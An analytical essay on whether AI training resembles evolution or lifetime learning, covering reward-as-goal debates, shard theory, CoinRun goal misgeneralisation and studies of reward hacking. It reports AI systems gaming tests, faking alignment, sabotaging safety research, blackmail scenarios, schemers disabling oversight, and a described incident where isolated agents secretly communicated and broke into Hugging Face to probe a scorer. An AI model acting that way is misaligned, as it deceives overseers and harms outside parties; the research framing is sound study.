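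AI-run research on AI is a different mechanism from anything in human history. People became more capable while their brains stayed nearly the same. Byrnes says the human parallel to AI systems designing better AI systems would be early humans breeding cleverer descendants or altering them with biotechnology.

Pope is fairly optimistic about this route. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI, from better use of training data to more efficient arithmetic, and expects almost none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. He also recommends testing the combinations, which researchers can do with existing models. His list is decent evidence about ordinary improvements, but it doesn't include the kind of change Byrnes expects, in which a system begins to learn in a new way on its own.

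Under matching (c), AI systems that do this research take over part of evolution's role, because they help choose the designs and rewards that shape their successors. Developers already give them some of this work. Developers have a great advantage over natural selection because they can look ahead and step in, but they lose some of that advantage whenever they stop checking the choices AI systems make for them.

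### Competition among AI systems

Natural selection could also act on AI systems themselves, separately from what happens inside training. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that it will, because AI systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and companies and armies copy those that give them an advantage. He expects selfish and deceptive systems to become more common because those traits help them spread. This would be selection in the literal sense, and it could happen even if gradient descent were nothing like evolution. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection favours selfishness much less reliably when intelligent people choose what to copy. They compare the present situation to domestication, where owners can favour docile animals even while competing fiercely with one another. They agree with Hendrycks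 about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Developers would then no longer choose which systems get copied, and selection would favour whichever systems were best at surviving and copying themselves.

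## Does a learner come to want its reward?

If AI training resembles learning within one lifetime, a trained system has learned from its reward much as a person learns from food or company. It doesn't follow that the system wants the reward. Take a robot whose trainer presses a button, which sends it a reward of 1, each time it puts a piece of rubbish in the bin. After months of this it cleans very well, and it might be pursuing any of four things:

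- The reward signal. It cleans because that gets the button pressed.
- The events that earned the reward. It wants rubbish in bins, whether or not anyone presses the button.
- Habits tied to particular situations. A crisp packet on the floor sets off a grab and a bin sets off a drop, with no wider aim.
- An unrelated goal for which high reward is useful. It wants to cover the city in solar panels, say, and cleans well because the trainer would reprogram a robot that cleaned badly.

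All four robots could have the same training record, but they behave differently once the trainer goes home and leaves the button on a table. The robot that wants the signal presses the button, and the one that wants rubbish in bins keeps cleaning. The robot with only habits picks up crisp packets but may ignore a kind of litter it has never seen, and the one with plans for the city leaves to find solar panels.

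### What one reward does to a network

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, use the same update for any action $a$ as for a language model's answer. Leaving out the average reward, it is

$$\Delta\theta=\epsilon\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

Suppose the robot has only two possible actions, binning the rubbish and pressing the button. The network keeps a score for each, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

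$$\pi(\text{bin})=\frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}}$$

Both scores start at zero, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot bins the rubbish and gets a reward of 1. The gradient is 0.5 for the binning score and −0.5 for the button score. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of binning rises to about 0.525. Ten such rewards in a row bring it to 0.69.

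Suppose that pressing the button would have given a reward of 10. That reward doesn't affect any of these updates, because the robot hasn't pressed the button. An action the agent never tries isn't reinforced, and the probability of pressing falls to 0.31 only because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. If the robot had pressed the button on its first turn, the same rule would have raised the probability of pressing to 0.73 in one step.

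So the result depends both on what the agent happens to try and on what gives the most reward. If the robot were equally likely to try each option, it would soon try the button, but most shortcuts to reward are harder to find by accident. If a shortcut takes ten steps, and an untrained agent gets each step right a tenth of the time, the agent will find it about once in ten billion attempts.

The network in this example also never observes its reward. The reward sets the size of a change to the parameters and plays no further part. (In some systems the network that acts shares parameters with one that predicts reward, so information about reward does get in.)

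### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds an influential argument on these mechanics. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. In his view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the grooves needn't have anything to do with reward.

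Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see everyone", which aren't about reward. If the person had been thinking about how strongly pizza would activate their reward circuits, the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and someone who often thought this way might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default. He compares it to worrying that a robot that learns to clean in a blue room will come to care about blue walls.

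Turner argues that agents selected for high reward in training won't necessarily want reward. Evolution selected for inclusive fitness and didn't get creatures that optimise for it, so "select for X and you get an agent that wants X" can't be a general rule. This argument is compatible with the view of Turner's close collaborator Quintin Pope that evolution is a very poor guide to AI training, because a single counterexample can refute a general rule even if it is of little use for predicting what a language model will want. Turner also points out, much as Hubinger and colleagues did with their red doors, that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it.

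Textbooks contain proofs that certain learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these proofs don't apply to real learners, because no real learner meets their conditions. If they applied to people, everyone would travel across the world for cocaine if its reward were big enough. One condition is that the learner tries every possible action, and an AI that did this even once would soon destroy itself.

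*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes between a target state, which an agent's actions aim at, and a success metric, which is used to score and correct the agent. Reward is by definition a success metric for a learner, and the dispute is over whether it also becomes a target state. A system whose parameters stay fixed after training still pursues target states but no longer learns from a success metric. People learn and act at the same time, which makes the two meanings easier to confuse.

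### Shard theory

Pope and Turner extended this picture into shard theory, a proposed account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes values as influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, their reward circuits respond, and the brain strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke. After many such events the person has a "friendship shard", which affects what they do around friends much more than how they fill in a tax form.

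Turner has estimated that most shards optimise for something only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Several shards can influence one decision, such as whether to go out with a friend the night before an exam. The theory defines value drift as a change in the balance between the shards that are active in everyday life. Cocaine causes drift because its huge reward strengthens the decision to take it so much that the new shard starts to influence ordinary choices.

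Shard theory predicts that the cleaning robot will learn a collection of tendencies somewhere between habits and a wish for clean floors. On this view, a developer who picks a reward function is choosing which tendencies to build, not writing down a goal. Turner therefore recommends that researchers stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and think about what each reward will reinforce. That's good advice if he is right, but it requires them to make a harder prediction. Pope and Turner describe moral reflection as a kind of deliberation among shards, but a developer can't predict from this which shards will prevail.

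**The objection from heritability.** Shard theory shares Byrnes's assumption that most of the brain learns from scratch, with genes contributing mainly crude rewards. Geoffrey Miller thinks the twin studies he cited against Turner's argument about the genome also refute this assumption, which he calls a version of the "blank slate" view of human nature. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variable genes:

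$$h^2\approx 2\,(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

A measure of political attitudes that correlates at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins would have a heritability of 0.4, about the figure Miller gives for political values. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same home typically made little difference. Miller adds that the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood. He would expect it to fall if genes set up a few rewards before birth and everything else came from experience.

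Pope replied that reward circuits keep working for life. A new reinforcement-learning agent acts at random whatever its reward function is, and the reward function affects its behavior only as training goes on. Likewise, if people are born with slightly different rewards, their values should come to reflect the differences as they get older. Byrnes takes a similar position in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He believes that genes predict personality fairly well and that parents make little difference outside cases such as abuse. He also believes that people acquire their goals by reinforcement learning in a brain whose world-model and value function start out random. A comment on Byrnes's essay suggests that genes could affect personality even less directly. Someone whose genes make them small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people, so they may learn to be more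 anxious without having any genes for anxiety.

This answers the objection, but Pope says shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, so the twin data can't support the theory either. Miller also cites heritable differences in the wiring of the neocortex. Pope can accept some of these, because a random starting point can still follow genetic rules about which areas connect and how densely. But the more detailed the inherited wiring turns out to be, the less accurate the assumption of a random starting point becomes.

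The twin results also weaken the case for setting an AI system's values by giving it a good upbringing. Within the normal range of homes, what parents do seems to matter less than the rewards and learning rules a child is born with. But twin studies don't measure influences that everyone in a population shares, and a common culture might be a very large one.

### Heroin, and agents that plan

Most people who avoid heroin have never tried it. Many of them believe it would feel wonderful, but they refuse it because they expect it would make them care about heroin more than about their work or their children, and they don't want to become that person. Going by the two-action example alone, we would miss this reason and conclude that they don't take heroin because nothing has ever reinforced taking it.

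Turner expects a capable cleaning robot to reason in the same way about its button. Pressing the button would reinforce pressing it, and a robot that came to care about the button would leave rubbish on the floor. A robot that cares about clean floors would therefore leave the button alone. Pope remarks that it might still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. That would be a form of power-seeking, which a trainer might not consider much better than pressing the button.

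Someone who wanted only pleasure over a whole lifetime would still have good reason to refuse heroin, so people's refusal of it is weaker evidence against reward as a goal than it first appears. The philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine" is a better test, because it would provide a lifetime of pleasant experiences without ruining anyone's health. Many people say they wouldn't get in, often because they would have to leave their families. Yet people seem to care about pleasure to some extent. Turner himself thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over eating pizza with no pleasure.

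Planning can also lead an agent towards reward. The agent can predict the outcome of each plan, estimate its reward with a learned value function, and choose an action it has never tried. The salt-starved rats did something like this when they ran to a lever that had only ever been followed by a disgusting taste.

Whether a planning robot goes for the button depends on what its estimate of reward is based on. Suppose it has put 100 pieces of rubbish in the bin and the trainer forgot to press the button for two of them. If the estimate depends only on rubbish going into the bin, the best constant prediction is 0.98, which gives a total squared error of 1.96. If it depends on the button going down, the error is zero. So a learner that can see the button and keeps improving its predictions of reward will tend to base its estimate on the button. A planner that uses this estimate will then reach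 for the button, even if it has never touched it before.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In September 2023 Turner added a note to his essay limiting it to model-free policy gradients, such as PPO and the simpler REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. That is a big concession, because people plan, at least when a decision is important. But the type of algorithm doesn't settle whether a learner comes to want its reward, because a planner's estimate may stay tied to rubbish, and a policy gradient can train a network that makes plans of its own.

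Language models combine features of both. Developers train them with the methods Turner's note covers, but pretraining has already taught them a lot about the world, including how developers train language models. A model working on a programming task might write in its reasoning that the tests only check the last line of output. If high reward follows, training strengthens that way of thinking, just as it would strengthen the pizza eater's thoughts about reward circuits. Turner wrote that he hadn't yet tried to analyse how pretraining affects his argument. He also acknowledged that training on many different tasks could favour thoughts about reward, because they help with every task, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes. Current training fits that description fairly well, which is probably the best reason to doubt that his conclusion applies to language models.

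### Desires that fit the reward too loosely or too closely

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) treats whether a learner comes to want its reward as a matter of degree. It considers a future AI that learns as Byrnes thinks the brain does, through two processes that both run all the time. One updates the AI's knowledge of the world. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, you learn a fact but gain no new desires. The other process changes desires in response to reward. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you want to do it again.

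Together, these processes make an agent's desires match its reward function more and more closely. Byrnes thinks this usually ends badly, because every reward function anyone has written contains mistakes, and an agent whose desires match it exactly also wants whatever the mistakes reward. If the reward depends on people giving positive feedback, a powerful enough agent could kidnap their families to get it. In the robot's case, the trainer would prefer an estimate based on rubbish, but one based on the button fits the rewards better.

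It might seem better, then, to stop updating the agent's desires at some point. An agent might do this for itself by avoiding experiences that would change them. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to get addicted, and he calls this sort of avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration". It is good for the developers if it protects desires they like, but bad if it keeps training from correcting one they don't.

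Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their desires by default, at least when they care about the distant future. For example, someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, because people also welcome some changes in their desires and describe themselves as older and wiser.

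Desires that stop changing too early cause different problems. Which desires the agent keeps may depend on what it happened to learn first. Byrnes worries more about how it will apply its concepts to new cases. If developers make an AI value "helpfulness" and then fix that desire in place, it will eventually meet a case where the word's usual associations conflict, such as whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would consider the case from several sides and notice how they felt about each. Byrnes doubts that an AI without humanlike social instincts would have similar feelings to guide it, so he thinks it might extend the concept in ways people would find absurd.

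One reader replied that models such as Claude already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and later training. The reader also doubted that innate instincts do as much as Byrnes supposes. For most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, including people who saw slaves suffer every day, and it took argument and culture to change that. Byrnes anticipates part of this reply in his essay, pointing out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario that a model handles well may not be new to it. This caution is reasonable, but it makes his prediction hard to test until something truly new turns up.

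Stopping early also helps only if the agent learns the right desire first. Byrnes compares "don't mislead people" with "don't get caught misleading people". Both require an idea of what the other person believes, so the honest version isn't obviously simpler. Getting caught has an immediate effect, because the other person gets annoyed, so Byrnes is fairly sure that an agent would learn to avoid getting caught first.

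Byrnes connects two failures that researchers usually discuss separately. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In his view, this happens when training fails to update the agent's desires, while reward hacking happens when training does update them and makes them worse. He doesn't offer a way to avoid both failures.

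### Several motives that fit the same training

Turner and Byrnes begin with how a learner changes. In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a model that begins with what training keeps. Their behavioural selection model concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning anything inside an AI system that influences its actions. They draw a causal graph of what those actions lead to. One path through such a graph, in simplified form, is

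$$\text{actions}\to\text{tests pass}\to\text{high reward}\to\text{pattern gets stronger}\to\text{influence after training}\to\text{long-term power}$$

The actions a pattern causes in training can therefore affect whether it influences the finished system. According to the model, we should expect a deployed AI to have the patterns whose actions did most to give them that influence.

An agent could want almost anything along this path for its own sake and behave identically in training, because getting one thing gets the others too. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of pattern that do equally well:

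- Fitness-seekers want influence after training, or something shortly before it on the path, such as reward.
- Schemers have some long-term goal, which could be nearly anything. They seek influence because power will help them achieve it.
- Kludges want a patchwork of things that led to reward in training, such as passing the visible tests and flattering the user.

All of these patterns would lead to cheating whenever cheating raised the reward. A pattern that matched the developers' intentions exactly would get slightly less reward wherever the reward was wrong. If one task in twenty has a faulty test that can only be passed by cheating, a pattern that never leads to cheating succeeds on at most 95% of tasks, while the others can reach 100%. Small errors in the rewards therefore steadily favour unintended motives.

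The differences show once circumstances change. A schemer might disable the system's oversight if that gave it more power, while a kludge that likes passing tests is unlikely to come up with such a plan. Similarly, the desire for status and the desire for children both helped some of our ancestors reproduce, but today they lead people into very different lives.

This reasoning identifies patterns that would do well but not whether training can reach them, which is Turner's complaint about arguments from selection. Gradient descent changes a network a little at a time, so a motive that would earn a perfect score may never develop if its half-formed versions all do badly. Turner suggests using selection to come up with possible failures, then asking how reinforcement could build each one. This seems the right way to combine the two approaches. For instance, scheming requires an agent that already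 has a long-term goal and understands its training, so it is more plausible in a well-informed language model than in a simple robot that starts from random parameters.

One of the model's authors later cautioned that it leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of AI systems' motives. An agent with a mix of urges could think at length about what it wants, decide that some of them conflict, and settle on a goal that no reward ever reinforced. The author also notes that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour. AI systems could likewise develop different motives during use as they get better memories, share more with one another and continue to learn.

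## What have trained agents pursued when conditions changed?

The four cleaning robots behaved alike until the trainer went home. Researchers can test real agents the same way by training them, changing something about their surroundings and observing what they pursue. The first experiments used simple video games, in which a goal could only be a place or an object. Later experiments used language models, which already have a concept of cheating before anyone rewards them for it.

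### The coin at the end of the level

In the two-dimensional computer game CoinRun, the player starts at the left, jumps over enemies and obstacles, and finishes the level by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it with PPO, rewarding them only for touching the coin. The game generates new levels endlessly, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising moves. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still played competently but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

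This is a real version of Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical maze with the red doors. It differs from reward hacking because the reward function described exactly what the experimenters wanted, and the agents still scored poorly on it.

Success rates can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin and sometimes failing.

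Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and more variation helped further. In the replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin's position varied only within the rightmost fifth of the training levels, but the agent then went for the coin anywhere in a level.

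A little variety in training, which can fix the problem in one game, was not enough in a maze game. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then no longer reliably in the corner. These experiments didn't provide a rule for predicting when a little variety will be enough.

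In another maze, agents were rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong by the training reward, because the rewarded object in training was always both yellow and a line.

The experiment with keys and chests comes closest to the human case. Agents got a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A few spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only displayed what they already had. Langosco and colleagues themselves compare this with evolution. Like Singh and colleagues,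 they suggest that proxies are often easier to learn because they turn up more often than the real goal.

An agent trained with PPO has two learned parts, an actor that selects actions and a critic, which is a value function used to help train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor moved the agent through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall. Training on a correct reward had produced a different error in each part, so an agent's value function may not show what the agent will do.

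The CoinRun result supports the weak claim in the evolution argument and answers one objection to it. Pope thought the gap between human goals and fitness was predictable because selection can't adjust what a brain learns. In CoinRun, gradient descent adjusted every parameter using the right reward, and a gap still appeared. But the lifetime comparison predicts the same failure, since the agents had always been running right when the reward arrived, so the result doesn't favour either comparison. It also doesn't show that the agents planned anything. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate an optimiser inside the network, and running right could be a habit.

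### Which goal survives a second round of training

Developers train language models in several stages, so it matters whether a goal from one stage lasts through the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes where the goal was a coloured shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal to produce 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

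To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen, and ran each pair 100 times. The choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training required sensible choices between such objects. When each object was given a single score, like a chess player's rating, the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs that hadn't been used to calculate them.

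Several things decided what an agent preferred:

- Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest.
- A preference from the first stage lasted through the second, even when the second goal had nothing to do with it.
- If both goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

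The last finding looks like blocking, in which a rat that already expects food after a light learns almost nothing about a sound added later. The likeness isn't an accident of description. Brown and Young took inspiration from a theory of animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, and built a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum. Training raises the goal's value until it reaches some level $v^*$ and then stops. Leaving out one complication, that training on one feature can also affect others, feature $i$ of the goal changes by

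$$\Delta v_i=\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,(v^*-V)$$

where $V$ is the goal's value before training, $s_i$ is how noticeable the feature is to the network, and the sum runs over the goal's features.

Suppose that $v^*$ is 1 and that all features are equally noticeable. The model then gives these values:

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
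| Black cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the start of the second stage, a black cross is already worth 0.5 because it's a cross. Only the other 0.5 is left to learn, so black ends up with half the value it would have had in a fresh agent. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage concerns it. If shapes were twice as noticeable as colours, the first stage would give 0.8 to the cross and 0.2 to red.

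The full model used 57 fitted parameters to describe 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the behavior of agents with two, and did so better than a version that considered only the last goal. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order matters less than the worked example might suggest. All the agents were the same type of network, each trained once. The objects in their world had clearly defined features, and real goals may not divide into features so neatly.

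This is the first of these experiments to favour the lifetime comparison, because a rule from animal learning made correct numerical predictions. It does so only mildly, because natural selection also improves a trait less when another already does the same job well enough. Any process that stops when the error is gone will behave a bit like this.

### When cheating spreads

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a November 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on coding tasks with tests that a program could fool. Models that learned to fool the tests also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training in one narrow kind of misconduct leads to broad misconduct elsewhere.

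MacDiarmid's team also found a very easy remedy, called inoculation prompting. During training, they told the models that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The models still learned to exploit them, but the misconduct didn't spread beyond that.

Jose and Stastny rebuilt the experiment with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail, and the instructions hinted at ways of passing anyway. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then had an AI auditor hold conversations designed to bring out misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a system that would monitor it from being introduced, and in another it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

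The five runs in which models learned to cheat without permission had combined scores between 0.25 and 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models whose instructions permitted cheating scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny report that giving this permission, called inoculation, had no measurable effect on the models tested in an earlier replication at the UK AI Security Institute.

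Natural selection would have given little reason to expect that permission to cheat would change how these models turned out. Selection responds to what a system does and how well it scores, and the models cheated and got the reward for it with or without permission.

Simple animal learning is a better comparison. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking only while a green light is on soon stops pecking when the light is off, and a sentence in a model's instructions might work like the light. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports this pattern in two smaller models. They almost always exploited a loophole when their instructions included an extra sentence from training, and hardly ever did when it was removed.

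There is also evidence that models can respond to such sentences as cues, with little regard for their meaning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models to imitate examples of bad behaviour that came with an inoculating instruction. The models then behaved well on standard questions. But instructions that looked like the inoculating one, including harmless ones and some that said the opposite, could set off misconduct. The effect was weaker but didn't disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, both of which are closer to how developers use reinforcement learning.

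The green light example still doesn't explain why a model rewarded for cheating on tests would also frame a colleague, which nobody had rewarded. The most likely explanation is pretraining. Most of what people write about cheats describes them as dishonest in other ways too, so rewarding cheating may strengthen everything the network associates with that kind of person. If the instructions allow the same act, it is obedience instead. People seem to learn from their own actions in a similar way. A boxer who is applauded for hitting an opponent needn't come to see himself as a violent man, but someone whose friends applaud him for hitting strangers might. A person who already knows what an action means is therefore a better comparison for the model than a rat or a pigeon.

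Jose and Stastny tested whether changing the model's beliefs about cheating beforehand would also work, as it should if meaning is what matters. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it under hostile questioning and approved of its own cheating answers. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Instructions that permitted cheating still helped, although one wording had become unreliable.

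The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the old link between cheating and misconduct despite their cheerful tone. Documents could create a new link, though. Another 19,000 documents said that models that cheat tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Learning to cheat didn't normally affect the model's ethics, but after training on these documents, it made the model give consequentialist reasons much more often. This fits Brown and Young's mazes, where what an agent had already learned affected what it learned from the next reward. It also means that a model's stated opinion of cheating doesn't reliably predict what the model will learn from cheating.

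The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, with four or five runs of each kind, and AI judges scored the results. The documents also contained very little text compared with the model's pretraining data, so a much larger set might have worked.

### What the July agents were after

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked more than to steal answers.

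Many of these agents knew their tasks were impossible as set. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the required way. An agent pursuing only the intended task would have reported this and stopped. Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the required answers without doing the work, but they held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. So they wanted the scorer to accept their answers, not just to have the right ones.

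That rules out some motives but leaves several, including wanting a passing score for its own sake and a habit of continuing until a checker accepts the work. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the same investigation, reports in a short summary that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting shared equipment or login details.

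A desire for a high score doesn't fully explain how some agents behaved. Agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Some of them thought they were already disqualified and so had little to lose, and one OpenAI researcher said that training had included cooperation with other agents in some cases. At least one agent gave up a risky experiment because the experiment might spoil the agent's own result.

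The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't connect any of this to a particular reward. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents often accepted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. The finding about the scorer is still good evidence that current agents can put enormous effort into the way they are judged. It fits Turner's suggestion that training on many different tasks could favour thoughts about reward, but it would also fit many other training histories, so it doesn't support any one of the comparisons over the others.

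### Correcting what an agent has learned

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether developers can remove bad behaviour by training a model again. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write code with security flaws and not mention them, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. After this, the models could pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers to prompts that hinted at programming, such as a request to write the answer as Python text.

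Mixing the good and bad examples had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time (GPT-4o) or 2.1% (GPT-4.1), compared with 25.0% and 43.3% with the Python format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

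Psychologists have seen a similar pattern in animals. In 1979 Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a tone in one box, then taught them in a different box that the tone was harmless. The rats were afraid again when they heard the tone in the first box. The later lesson hadn't erased the earlier one, and the surroundings determined which of them the rats acted on. This comparison between AI training and learning within a lifetime gives developers a practical reason to test a corrected model in conditions like those in which it went wrong.

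A more encouraging result comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and got a score, then tried again for up to 48 hours. For each of three to five safety tests, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

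$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{old score}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 90% on a test has closed three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by doing very well on two tests and making no progress on a third. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

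For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model on another test that the agents hadn't been told about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the faults in nearly all of the longer conversations with an AI auditor. When the agents optimised for just one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Similarly, the agents in the coin experiment learned to look for the coin only when its position varied during training.

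For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human one every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit.

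The automated researchers sometimes cheated as well. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, and in most of them an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues did not report any of these cases as a successful method.

Chen and colleagues' agents started from a named fault, tried a remedy and checked it within the hour. Natural selection does nothing like this, so the result favours the comparison with breeding or with the whole research field. The method also needs a test for each fault, which is the weakness that comparison predicts. Chen and colleagues say they didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Dubiński and colleagues' results are a reason to check for hidden triggers too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard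 to judge, the work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor the AIs doing the research notice, even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage anything. Developers could then be confident that a model is safe when it isn't.

### Predictions and results

Nobody wrote down predictions from all three comparisons before these experiments, so the table gives what each comparison would reasonably have led someone to expect. The entries deserve some suspicion because it's easier to make a comparison fit once the result is known.

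| Result | Evolution as the training run | Learning in one lifetime | Breeding, or the research field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ran past the coin although the reward was correct | Expected | Expected: they had always been running right when the reward came | Expected, until someone varies the levels |
| Moving the coin in 2% of training levels largely fixed this | Surprising if mismatches are hard to avoid | Expected, though not that so little would be enough | Expected |
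| Early goals lasted and limited what agents learned later | Possible, but with no rule for how much | Expected, with a rule from animal conditioning | No clear prediction |
| Cheating on tests spread to unrelated misconduct | Some unintended aim, but not this one | Not expected from animals; plausible for people, who know what cheating means | No clear prediction |
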